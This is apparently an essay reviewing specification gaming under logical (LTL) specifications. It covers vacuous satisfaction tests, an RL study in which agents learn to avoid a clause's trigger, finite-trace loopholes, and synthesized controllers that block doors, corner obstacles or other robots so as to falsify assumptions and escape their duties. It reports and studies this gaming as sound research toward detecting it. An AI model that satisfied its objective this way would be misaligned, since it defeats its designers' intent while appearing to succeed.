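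Contracts between people work even when they are incomplete because law and custom fill the gaps. If someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase appears in the way, the worker will walk around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker understands that breaking one has consequences. A robot with the same reward has no reason to avoid the vase, and neither does a robot given a formula that requires only that the boxes reach the other side.

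Someone who thinks of the vase can add the clause G ¬broken. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients. Nobody would then care about the vase, and the clause would forbid the right action. This mistake leads to failure rather than gaming, but it shows why patching a formula one clause at a time may not bring it closer to what people want.

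They also discuss a result from economics about tasks that are only partly measurable. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Formulas invite a similar problem because their authors will tend to write clauses about what sensors can reliably detect. A designer can reduce the weight on a reward term to soften its effect on the rest of the task, but can only include or omit a clause in a yes-or-no formula.

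### Proofs and the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticises proposals such as that of Dalrymple and colleagues, mainly because mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify its landing software, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. According to one analysis he cites, software failures make up only about 20% of the total risk to Mars missions.

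Similarly, a proof that the office robot satisfies its formula would be about the propositions *mess*, *clean* and *docked*, and about a model of how the robot's actions change them, so the floor could still be dirty.

A reader's comment on the essay objects that Dickson attacks stronger claims than the proposals make. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies, but one actual proposal is for synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, and this narrower property is much easier to prove, but it does not cover pathogens that nobody thought to include. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a milder sceptic in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers "substantially over-claim".

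*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends Skalse and colleagues' theorem to errors in the model of the world. In the paper's terms, a model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. On large sets of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the ranking of all policies is the same in both.

A gap in the specification can also create a gap in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover the effects relevant to the safety specification. If the specification doesn't mention vases, the model need not contain any, and a proof based on the model won't reveal that the robot breaks them.

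### Where the error can go

If a formula removes the risk of badly chosen weights, several other kinds of error remain or take its place.

| Error | What goes wrong | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Unexercised clause | The agent satisfies a conditional because its trigger never occurs | The robot faces the wall all day and never detects a mess |
| Falsified assumption | The formula requires good behaviour only under some condition, and the agent makes the condition false | The robot has to clean only while the corridor is clear, so it blocks the corridor |
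| Omitted constraint | The author wants something that no clause mentions | The robot throws away someone's papers |
| Faulty translation | The formula differs from the instruction it is meant to express | The robot should return to its dock, but it starts the day there, so F docked is true from the first step |
| Faulty label | A proposition is true when the thing it describes is not | The robot covers a spill with a rug, and the vision system reports a clean floor |

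A hand-crafted reward is just as likely to contain some of these errors, since it can also omit the papers or rely on a bad classifier. But the robot that faces the wall is exploiting the structure of the formula. The formula gives it an incentive not to see any litter, whereas a reward for each piece of litter would give it an incentive to look for some.

Translation errors are common even in careful technical work. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications written in the proof language Lean, found that some did not match the English descriptions they were meant to formalize. The most common semantic error was misinterpreting the whole problem.

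### Why moving the error may still help

Supporters of logical specifications can accept this and reply that moving errors is worthwhile if it leaves fewer of them or makes them easier to find. *Intent Formalization* (2026) makes this case for software written by AI. Someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list may want to keep one copy of each number, or to remove every number that occurs more than once. A formal specification of the output settles which is meant, and software can then check the code against it.

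Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that verified code satisfies its specification even on "weird edge cases that you didn't think of testing". A reviewer can then concentrate on the specification and its assumptions, which may be much shorter than the code.

Whether errors in a formula are easier to find depends on their type. Kress-Gazit and Torfah explain that synthesis tools detect a specification that is too strict, because no controller can satisfy it. A specification that is too weak, which is the kind that leads to gaming, is harder to detect because the tool returns a controller without identifying which of its behaviours the user never specified.

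To stop the arbiter from giving grants that nobody requested, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest changing G(request → F grant) to G(request ↔ F grant), where ↔ means "if and only if". But if a client makes no request at step 1 and then makes one at step 2, the new formula forbids any grant from step 1 on and also requires one at step 2 or later. No controller can do both, so a synthesis tool would report the mistake. It would not have flagged the original formula, which allowed the unwanted grants.

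Tools can help with weak formulas by flagging clauses that have no effect. But Kress-Gazit and Torfah observe that a complete specification cannot be formally defined, because completeness depends on what the user wants.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that a formula may be wrong and that an agent could exploit it. Much of their disagreement is about how often each kind of error occurs. Formulas should prevent a good deal of gaming if most of it comes from badly chosen weights and from rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly. They will prevent much less if most of it comes from omitted constraints and faulty labels, which affect formulas and hand-crafted rewards alike.

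Deciding whether people should avoid formulas requires comparing them directly with hand-crafted rewards on the same tasks. Even a complete count of the errors in formulas wouldn't be enough, since hand-crafted rewards may be worse.

The sides also differ over who can find the errors. If a formula has half as many mistakes as a reward but reviewers miss twice the share of them, it is no safer. An expert in logic can work out which runs a formula accepts but may not know which of those the office's owner would dislike. The owner knows what the robot should do, but may not notice that it can satisfy F docked without ever returning to its dock.

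## Policies that satisfy a formula without exercising it

The office robot that faces the wall all day achieves only vacuous satisfaction of G(mess → F clean), meaning that the formula is true but part of it has no effect on whether it is true. Engineers who check hardware designs encountered this problem long before researchers trained agents on formulas, and they developed a test for it.

### The replacement test

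Hardware engineers use model checking, in which software searches every possible run of a mathematical model of a design for one that violates a formula. A violation gives them a specific run to study. If the software finds none, the design may be correct, or it may satisfy the formula for a trivial reason.

Beer and colleagues proposed the first formal test for such cases, and Kupferman and Vardi later generalised it. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, explain the test with a device that must answer requests:

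G(request → F ready)

The engineer replaces one part of the formula with true or false, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the design again. If the design still passes, that part did not affect the first result. Replacing *ready* with false means that no request can ever be answered, so the formula reduces to G ¬request. A design that satisfies this stricter formula never receives a request. Replacing *request* with true gives G F ready, which requires the design to become ready again and again, whether or not it receives any requests.

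Testing a whole formula takes roughly one extra check per part, according to a result that *LASA* (2025) uses when generating security properties for chips with a language model.

Engineers can also apply the test to a recording of a single run, as *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) does. One of its examples requires that, within 10 seconds, a vehicle's speed either exceeds 100 or goes on to exceed 80 within a further 10 seconds. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first condition cannot matter in any run of any vehicle, and the fault lies entirely with whoever wrote the requirement. A tool that treats the two conditions as unrelated propositions will miss this redundancy.

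The test is less reliable when the same proposition occurs more than once. For example, the rule G on ∨ G ¬on requires a lamp to be either always on or always off. A flickering lamp breaks this rule, yet the test suggests that the lamp's state is irrelevant, because replacing both occurrences of *on* with true makes the rule true, and so does replacing both with false. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that trying both constants is enough in ordinary propositional logic. In temporal logic, a proposition can change from step to step, which neither constant represents. Later definitions therefore consider every possible pattern of values for the repeated proposition.

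### Harmless and alarming cases

Most industrial model-checking tools include some form of vacuity detection, according to *timed vacuity*, but their users don't always welcome the results. Ben-David and Kupferman describe a traffic light that must satisfy G(car → F green), so that every approaching car eventually gets a green light. Many traffic lights turn green periodically, whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light would still satisfy the formula if *car* were replaced by true, so a tool reports that it satisfies the formula vacuously, even though nothing is wrong with the light. The formula mentions cars because engineers apply the same formulas to many traffic lights, including some that respond to traffic.

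When tools raise many false alarms of this kind, designers start to ignore them, so some tools report only certain types of vacuity. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) describe one type that seems to deserve attention every time. "Temporal antecedent failure" extends to temporal logic the case of a conditional whose trigger never occurs, and in their experience it always indicates a problem in the model, its environment or the formula.

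Ben-David and Kupferman suggest ranking the alarms by probability. They calculate how likely the stricter formula is to hold in an infinite run where each proposition is true at each step with probability 1/2. The probability is 0 for G ¬request and 1 for G F ready. Chance would therefore not produce a run in which the device never receives a request, so the designer should look at that alarm first. The G F ready alarm may still be useful, because the designer may not know that the device becomes ready regardless of requests.

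In hardware verification, the design is fixed before anyone applies the test. A learning agent's policy depends on its reward, so the agent may learn to avoid the condition that triggers a clause.

### Two routes across a frozen lake

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a 2026 preprint by Lorenzo Bacchiani, measures how often this happens in some small environments. Its main example is FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. In this version, one optional square (*act*) creates a duty to visit another square (*reset*) afterwards. The formula is

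F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One visits the act square and later the reset square, and the other avoids the act square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so an evaluation that reports only success and reward can't distinguish them.

The replacement test can. With *reset* replaced by false, nothing can discharge the duty, and the formula becomes

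F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

The route that avoids the act square still satisfies this stricter formula, so the reset duty had no effect on whether that route satisfied the original one. The other route violates the stricter formula.

Bacchiani turns the test into a score for a whole policy. Write φ for the original formula and φ⁺ for the stricter one. The conditional vacuity score is

V(π) = P(run satisfies φ⁺, given that it satisfies φ)

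If 80 of a policy's 100 runs satisfy φ and 60 of those never visit the act square, the score is 60/80 = 0.75. The score excludes the 20 failed runs because a run that violates φ cannot satisfy it vacuously, and it is undefined for a policy with no successful runs.

A high score may be due more to the map than to the agent. If a wall surrounded the act square, every successful policy would score 1. Bacchiani therefore also calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score possible for a policy that satisfies φ with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because an agent can always take the route through both squares.

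### What the reward did to the choice of route

Bacchiani trained 50 policies on FrozenLake with each of three rewards, using different random seeds. The first was the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula. The second was a sparse acceptance reward. The third added shaping, which also rewards the agent for getting closer to satisfying the formula. He then compared each policy's vacuity score with the average for other policies that had nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward.

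| Reward | Average difference in vacuity from matched policies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 |
| Shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Under the sparse reward, 44 of the 50 policies scored above their matches.

These averages can be read as counts because this version of FrozenLake involves no chance, so a policy that always picks its preferred action follows the same route on every run and scores either 0 or 1. If all the trained policies did this, the averages correspond to 44 of 50 policies avoiding the act square under the sparse reward, 28 of 49 under the task reward and 24 of 50 under shaping. (One policy trained on the task reward never satisfied the formula, so it has no score.) Avoidance was common even among agents that were not rewarded for satisfying the formula, and rewarding the formula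 at the end of the run made it much more common.

Bacchiani proves that, for the kind of shaping he used, the intermediate rewards cancel out and the same policies remain optimal. Both routes are optimal under either the sparse or the shaped reward, so the difference in results must arise during learning. A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that an agent still moving partly at random would start earning the sparse reward sooner on the route that avoids the act square. On that route it only has to reach the goal, whereas an agent that steps on the act square must then visit the reset square before the goal.

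Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, a second learning algorithm and other learning settings, and argues that these checks make the effect hard to dismiss as an accident. But the evidence comes from one small grid in a single-author preprint. The agents stored a separate value for each combination of state, time and action, which is impossible in most realistic tasks, and agents based on neural networks may explore differently. The experiment shows that a reward for satisfying a formula can steer agents away from one of its clauses, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

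### Triggers that no agent met

In Bacchiani's version of Taxi, another standard exercise, the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. He added a maintenance warning. If the taxi enters the warning condition, it must visit a maintenance location, R, before the run ends:

F pickup ∧ F dropoff ∧ G(warning → F visit R)

Every trained policy completed the trip and avoided the warning, whichever reward it learned from. The taxi therefore never needed to go for maintenance, so the satisfaction probabilities alone don't show whether it had learned to.

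Bacchiani classifies this as "invariance", meaning that the reward doesn't change the clause's role, and advises designers not to credit the learner with the behaviour. That advice is sound, but the cause of the behaviour is less clear. A result meets his criteria for invariance with either a calculated floor or uniform results among the trained policies, and uniform results don't prove that the environment forced them. He trained only five policies with each reward, on runs of 22 steps. Perhaps all 15 policies avoided the warning because going to R would have used up time.

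Two further cases come from OfficeWorld, a grid in which an agent delivers coffee and mail to an office. In one, the formula forbids stepping on decorations, but the map has an equally good route around them. All the agents took such a route, so obeying the clause never required a worse one. A clause like this can pass the replacement test without affecting what the agent does. Replacing *decoration* with true turns G ¬decoration into a clause that no run can satisfy, so every successful run appears to depend on it.

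In the other case, the agent may collect the coffee and the mail in either order, and the formula lists the two orders as alternatives. Each policy uses one order and leaves the other part of the formula unused. Each part was vacuous in about half of the policies, with no clear difference between the rewards. This vacuity is expected because an "or" requires only one alternative to hold, so training should not try to remove it.

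Environments can also force an agent to exercise a clause. In the simulated water tank from the same study, the agent had to exercise the rules about switching between modes.

### Deleting a clause and training again

Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can easily mislead us about whether the clause influenced the agent. Every run that satisfies the full formula also satisfies the version without the clause. A policy that satisfies the full formula with probability 1 therefore also satisfies the shorter one with probability 1. Under a sparse acceptance reward, no policy can do better on either objective.

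Deleting the reset clause from the FrozenLake formula leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. The route through the reset square and the route that avoids it both earn the full reward under either formula. If an agent trained on the full formula takes the first route and another trained on the shorter formula takes the second, the deletion may have caused the difference, or the agents may have chosen arbitrarily between two equally rewarded routes.

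The theorem is about which policies are optimal, but a learner may find some optimal policies more often than others. Bacchiani's FrozenLake result depends on this. A consistent difference over many training runs could therefore show that a clause influenced learning, though a difference between two runs could not. The theorem also doesn't apply when no policy can satisfy the full formula every time.

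Instead of deleting a whole clause, an experimenter can weaken it by replacing one part with the constant that makes the formula easier to satisfy. Many of these experiments fail to show which part mattered because replacing either part has the same effect. In G(act → F reset), for example, replacing *act* with false makes the clause true, and so does replacing *reset* with true.

To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published task specifications. Of these, 149 came from DeepLTL, a method for training one agent on many LTL tasks, and 24 from work on reward machines. The specifications contained 4,526 occurrences of subformulas. The screen excluded 3,482 occurrences because it flagged weakening them as a duplicate, and 1,297 because the formula could not hold without them (some fell into both groups). The remaining 631, or 14%, survived the screen, but none of the survivors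 from the DeepLTL files passed every check.

He trained no agents on these specifications, so the other 86% are cases where this experiment would be hard to interpret, not cases of vacuous satisfaction.

In another experiment, on FrozenLake, Bacchiani avoided the problem by using two contradictory formulas, one requiring a visit to the act square and the other forbidding it. He trained 50 agents on each, and all of them satisfied their formula. On a statistical measure, the squares the two groups visited differed by 0.618, above the threshold of 0.026 for differences due to chance. This is unsurprising, but it confirms that his method can detect a formula's influence when the formulas require different behavior.

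### When vacuity is gaming

A vacuous run is gaming only if the formula's author would reject it. On the frozen lake, this depends on what the squares represent. If *act* means switching on a heater and *reset* means switching it off, an agent that reaches the goal without the heater has done nothing wrong. If *act* means collecting an ice sample and *reset* means sealing its container, the author presumably wanted a sample but forgot to require one. The formula, the two routes and the vacuity scores are the same in both cases.

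Even a complete list of labels may not be enough to tell whether the office robot did its job. Suppose that on Monday nobody drops anything, and the robot patrols the office and returns to its dock. On Tuesday people drop litter all day, and the robot faces the wall until it is time to dock. The owner would accept the robot's behavior on Monday but not on Tuesday. Yet the vision system reports a clean floor at every step on both days. If the robot also docks at the same time, the two traces are identical, so any test that uses only the trace must give both days the same result.

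A policy can also game a specification while exercising every clause. A robot that drops a wrapper and picks it up triggers and fulfills its cleaning duty. So does a robot that covers a spill with a rug, as far as its vision system can detect. Both robots' days have a vacuity score of 0 for *clean*, so an auditor who searched only for vacuous clauses would pass them.

Counting vacuous cases can therefore overstate or understate gaming. Vacuity means that evidence is missing. If a robot detected no messes on the days it satisfied the formula, its owner can't tell from that record whether it is an excellent cleaner or a useless one.

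### Loopholes at the end of a run

Most training runs stop after a limited time, which makes some formulas much easier to satisfy. On an endless run, G F clean requires the floor to be clean again and again, forever. On a finite run, it requires only that the floor is clean at the last step, because that step counts as "now or later" for every step before it. A robot could therefore satisfy the formula by leaving the office filthy all day and mopping it just before closing.

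F G clean, which on an endless run requires the floor to become clean and stay clean, also reduces to a condition on the last step. The two formulas are therefore equivalent on finite traces, despite having different meanings on endless runs. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats a general warning from De Giacomo and Vardi, who introduced LTLf, that directly nesting temporal operators produces uninteresting formulas on finite traces.

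A formula can even lose its content completely. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) considers the requirement that a signal g eventually settles at true or at false:

F G g ∨ F G ¬g

Every finite trace satisfies this, because g must have one value or the other at the last step. The paper proposes a more cautious verdict based on how long the signal has held its value. A signal that has been steady for the last four steps gets "presumably true", and one that changed at the last step gets "presumably false". The verdict still depends on when the recording stops. Cutting the steady trace at step 5 changes its verdict to "presumably false".

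The operator X, "next", needs a special rule because the last step has no successor. For example, G(spill → X mopped) requires the robot to mop up any spill by the next step. Bacchiani uses a "strong" next, which is always false at the end of a trace, so a spill at the last step makes the run a failure whatever the robot does. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) also defines a "weak" next, which is always true there. The weak version is fairer to a robot that runs out of time, but it also lets a robot spill something at the last step without violating the formula.

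An agent that can end its own run can also exploit the formula by stopping early. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of a collision at each step. It satisfies G ¬collision on about 37% of runs that last 100 steps and on about 82% of runs that last 20. The shorter runs raise its satisfaction probability without lowering its risk of collision per step.

A second requirement, such as F goal, limits this because the agent has to finish something before it stops. But if the office robot's run ends as soon as it docks, the robot can satisfy F docked at nine in the morning, before anyone has spilled anything, and never have to clean. Docking early is also safer than waiting, because a mess still on the floor at the end would violate the formula.

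Bacchiani's agents couldn't do this, because their runs lasted for a fixed number of steps. The office's owner could also fix the end of the run by evaluating the formula at six in the evening, wherever the robot is then.

### Making the trigger occur

The simplest way to stop an agent from satisfying a clause by avoiding its trigger is to require the trigger. Adding F act to the FrozenLake formula means the agent must visit the act square, and therefore the reset square as well. This is right if the author wanted the ice sample. But adding F mess to the office robot's formula would be a mistake, because on a tidy day the robot could satisfy it only by making a mess.

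Bacchiani's advice has a similar problem. If two policies perform equally well, he suggests choosing the less vacuous one, or retraining towards it, because the more vacuous policy hasn't shown how it behaves when the clause matters. For a clause about what to do after starting a fire, this would favour a policy that starts fires over one that never does.

He also recommends tests that force the trigger to occur, which avoid the difficulty because the tester creates the situation. The owner can drop litter in the office, and a taxi's designer can start some runs with the maintenance warning already on. The tester should also record the trigger independently of the agent's sensors. If someone has dropped ten wrappers and the robot's trace contains no mess, the owner can tell that the robot is facing the wall.

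Reports of how often a policy satisfies its formula could also count vacuous successes separately. Researchers in process mining, who compare records of business processes with rules, already make this distinction. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) treats a trace in which a rule's trigger never occurs as neither an ordinary success nor a violation. If the office robot satisfies its formula on 97 days out of 100 but detects a mess on only 7 of those 97, the owner should see both numbers. The first number alone would suggest that the robot cleans reliably, even though it detected nothing to clean on 90 of those days.

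## Controllers that satisfy a specification by breaking its assumptions

A delivery robot can't reach the next room if someone keeps the door shut all day. Its designer may therefore write an assume–guarantee specification, which requires deliveries only if the door behaves as assumed. The robot can then satisfy the specification either by making the deliveries or by making the assumption false.

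This loophole is best known from controller synthesis, also called reactive synthesis, where an algorithm builds the controller from the formula. The specification has the form A → G, where A is the assumptions about the environment and G is the controller's guarantees. The algorithm treats the task as a game in which, at each step, the environment makes a move, such as opening a door, and the controller responds. If some strategy makes A → G true whatever the environment does, the algorithm returns it as the controller. Otherwise, it reports that the specification is unrealizable.

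Synthesis from full LTL can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so many tools accept only a restricted form called GR(1). Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its central condition as

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

If every p keeps recurring on an endless run, every q must too. For specifications of this form, the computation grows only with the square of the number of states.

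### A robot beside a closed door

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a robot whose mission depends on a door. They make two assumptions about the door: it is open again and again, and it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. If the mission is to deliver parcels, the specification is

(GF open ∧ G((near ∧ ¬open) → X ¬open)) → GF delivered

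The designer expects the robot to wait a short distance away until the door opens and then go through, which works if the door stays open long enough. But the robot can instead park beside the closed door. Under the second assumption, the door can't open while the robot is beside it, so the door stays closed forever and the first assumption is false. The specification only requires deliveries if the assumptions hold, so the robot satisfies it without delivering any parcels.

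GR(1) tools usually interpret the implication more strictly than this, requiring the controller to obey safety rules, such as G ¬collision, for as long as the environment obeys its own. The stricter reading doesn't help here, because the parked robot stops making deliveries without breaking any safety rule.

Ehlers and colleagues found similar behaviour in a controller for a robot that patrols between two cells of a grid. The robot shares the grid with a moving obstacle, which could be a person. Their specification assumed that the obstacle would eventually move away whenever it had been next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle was in a corner, the robot went to its goal only if it was already very close. Otherwise it broke the assumption by moving to trap the obstacle so that it couldn't move away.

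A controller may break its specification's assumptions even when it could have completed its task. In an example from *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019), two robots share a six-cell maze. The first must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. Both can succeed if they take turns in the middle passage. Instead, the synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move up, then enters the lower left corner and stays there forever. This breaks the assumption because the second robot can never visit that corner again, so the first no longer has to visit its own corners. According to the paper, slugs and similar tools regularly produce such strategies.

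On the frozen lake, the learning process influenced which of two equally rewarded routes the agents took. Synthesis involves no learning and its algorithms are exact, so the fault here is in the formula. Blocking the other robot and taking turns with it both satisfy the formula, and the algorithm uses no other information that would favor taking turns.

### Testing a specification for the loophole

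In 2010, Klein and Pnueli introduced the term "well-separated" for specifications whose assumptions the controller cannot force the environment to break. Software can test for this before anyone builds a controller. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe the test, which keeps the assumptions, lifts all restrictions on the controller and gives it an impossible goal:

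A → false

A controller can satisfy this formula only by making A false. If the algorithm finds a winning strategy from any state the game can reach, the specification is not well-separated. The doorway specification fails the test because parking beside the closed door is a winning strategy. Like the replacement test for vacuity, this test substitutes a constant for part of a formula. However, it covers every possible controller rather than one finished design.

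A specification that fails the test can still have good controllers. The maze specification fails it too, but the two robots can take turns.

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) had already set a similar condition, that some environment must be able to satisfy the assumption. This excludes the assumption F *out* ("eventually *out*"), where *out* is one of the system's own outputs. With that assumption, a system could escape all its obligations by never producing *out*.

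In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (2010), D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues use the term "anomalous" for controllers that satisfy a specification by breaking its assumptions. Their main example is a factory where a robot arm has to keep producing two products, A and B, as long as raw materials for both keep arriving. In the model, an item can arrive again only after the arm has put it in the out tray. An arm that made only A and left every B where it arrived would stop further arrivals of B. The assumption that both materials keep arriving would then be false, so the factory would never have to produce B.

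D'Ippolito and colleagues restrict the specifications their method accepts, partly to avoid anomalous controllers. The restrictions follow the established requirements engineering principle of separating descriptions of how the environment behaves from statements of what the system should achieve.

### How often authors leave the loophole open

In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested 79 specifications and concluded that it is common for a specification to let the controller break its assumptions. They also developed a way to find a minimal set of assumptions that causes this fault. The editor for the synthesis language *Spectra* (2019) includes these checks and can highlight the assumptions responsible and compute a strategy that breaks them.

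Some of the best evidence about how people encounter the problem comes from *Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma’ayan and Maoz, 2023), which followed 20 students in a semester-long university course. Working in pairs, they used Spectra to build controllers for robots, a vacuum cleaner and a road junction, and wrote 88 specifications in 599 versions. Six teams reported specifications that were not well-separated. In many cases they noticed only after watching the controller run for a while, because the synthesis tool had produced it without any warning.

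One of these teams had assumed that an engine fault would disappear in the same step that the robot reached its starting point. But the environment moves first in the game, so the fault is already on or off when the robot chooses its move. The robot could break the assumption by entering the starting point while the fault was on. The team fixed this by having the fault disappear one step later.

The students were new to formal methods, so experts may make this mistake less often. But the tools didn't always make the problem easy to fix. One team asked for a strategy that broke its assumptions and got one with more than 150 states, which it couldn't follow. All the participants also found bugs in specifications that were realizable and well-separated. For example, one team had written assumptions where it needed guarantees, and neither check detected the mistake.

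Specification writers often add assumptions because a specification is unrealizable without them, but a new assumption can create a loophole. *Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (2020) describes a surveillance drone that must always eventually land. No controller could guarantee this, because the environment could send endless low-battery warnings and block every command. An assumption intended to prevent this led to controllers that took off, hovered until the battery ran down and then landed, meeting all their goals without ever ordering the drone to fly anywhere. The assumption that finally worked allowed a battery warning only once, and only after a command to move.

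An assumption can also be false even when the controller does nothing to break it. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a specification that assumed the forklift's distance sensor would read "clear" after a turn. In a corner of a real room, the forklift turned, faced another wall and stopped. Preventing controllers from breaking their assumptions wouldn't have helped, because the shape of the room made this one false.

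### Rewriting the assumptions

An author who notices the doorway loophole can close it by replacing GF open with

GF(open ∨ near)

Under this assumption, the door has to keep opening only while the robot stays away from it. A robot that parks beside the door now makes the assumption true, so the specification requires it to make deliveries, and it violates the specification by staying parked. A robot that waits at a distance can still rely on the door to open.

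Ehlers and colleagues accept that this kind of change works for the door, but they argue against relying on it. The cases a robot can exploit may be numerous and hard to find, and whoever writes the specification would have to add an exception for each. Requiring deliveries unconditionally doesn't work either, because no controller can guarantee them if the door may stay shut.

### Changing the synthesis algorithm

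Several research groups have instead changed the algorithm so that it rejects controllers that block their environment. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, rank controllers by how well they cooperate. In their example, an IT company has promised that whenever a customer's computer breaks, it will either deliver a new one or repair the old one and also bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way to the customer eventually clears, and that a technician who can get there will eventually fix the computer.

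A company can fulfil this contract by blocking the road forever and doing nothing else, but this behaviour ranks lowest among those that fulfil it. Leaving the road open and sending a technician with the supplies ranks higher because the assumptions can still hold, and if they do, the customer gets what the company promised.

The algorithm builds a controller with the highest rank the specification allows, and the controller can move to a higher rank later if the environment's behaviour makes this possible. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential, as for ordinary synthesis from LTL. The ranking also leaves some choices to whoever writes the specification. Suppose the company blocks the road but keeps supplying new computers. It keeps its promise whether or not the assumptions hold, but makes the assumptions impossible to satisfy. Neither this company nor the one that sends a technician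 ranks above the other.

Ehlers and colleagues developed a method for GR(1) specifications that takes less computation. Their controllers must always keep it possible for both the assumptions and the guarantees to hold. The running time is singly exponential in the number of propositions, the same as for standard GR(1) synthesis. Majumdar and colleagues impose a closely related requirement called non-conflictingness, which says that the controller must always leave the environment able to satisfy its recurring assumptions. Their algorithm needs an extra level of nested computation, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states. In the maze, it produced the strategy in which the robots take turns.

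These methods keep it possible for an assumption to hold, but they don't guarantee that it will, and they set no deadline. As Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge, a cooperative version of the patrolling robot could still corner a person, provided it eventually let the person out.

An author can't get the same protection by adding a general clause to the formula, because, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, non-conflictingness is not a property of a single trace. If a door stays shut throughout a run, the robot may have prevented it from opening, or the door may have been free to open but didn't. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what could have happened in other runs. GF(open ∨ near) works only because its author already knows how this robot can block this door.

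*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents a method for building controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption. It also presents faster ways to detect specifications that allow a controller to do so.

According to *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023), the method that Bloem, Chockler and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) automatically generates example runs from the syntax of the formula and forces the controller to include them. For the doorway, an example might be a run in which the door keeps opening and the robot keeps delivering. A robot that always parked beside the door could not produce such a run. The 2023 paper notes that the controller isn't guaranteed to generalise from the examples. The robot might deliver in the example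 run but park if the door opened at a different time. Users also can't supply their own examples, although the 2023 paper suggests asking them whether the generated ones are desirable.

### Checking the finished controller

Conner and colleagues leave the synthesis algorithm unchanged and inspect each controller before a robot runs it. They compared ways of writing specifications for a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that fetches groceries, and a quadcopter, which they also flew. Some specifications combined a fairness assumption about actions the robot retries after a failure with a memory of actions it had yet to complete. For these, synthesis could succeed but return a controller that entered a cycle from which it could never reach its goal.

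Their auditing program searches the finished controller for such traps, as well as for deadlocks and violations of the rules for starting actions. If it confirms a fault, the software doesn't turn the controller into an executable program. Failing the well-separation test only produces a diagnosis, which makes sense because the specification may still have a good controller. The audit is also narrower than the methods that change the algorithm. A controller can pass it without being non-conflicting, and the audit can detect a trap only if the designer has specified the goal.

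### The same formula as a reward

All these controllers came from synthesis algorithms, but an agent trained on an assume–guarantee formula would have a similar incentive. Suppose each run lasts one day, and the agent receives a sparse acceptance reward for

F open → F delivered

If the robot keeps away from the door, the door opens every day and the robot delivers on 95% of days, so its satisfaction probability is 0.95. If it parks beside the closed door, the door never opens and the robot delivers nothing, but its satisfaction probability is 1. Training that maximises this probability therefore favours parking beside the door.

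The designer can avoid this by rewarding F delivered alone. Synthesis needs the assumption because without it the controller would have to succeed against every possible door, including one that never opens. A learning agent needs only a high probability of success with the doors it meets. Under the simpler formula, the parked robot scores 0 and the other robot still scores 0.95. If the door sometimes stayed shut whatever the robot did, the other robot's score would fall but stay above 0. A designer who reuses a synthesis or verification specification as a training objective should check whether the agent can influence the specification's assumptions, and drop any that were included only to make a guarantee possible.

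## Constraints and side effects that the formula leaves out

A robot can trigger and satisfy every clause of its formula, without making the assumptions false, and still do something that the formula's author would never have allowed. The formula then has an omitted constraint, which is a requirement that the author had but didn't write down.

Only the propositions in a formula affect whether a run satisfies it. F kitchen is therefore true of any run in which the robot reaches the kitchen, even if it smashes a vase on the way.

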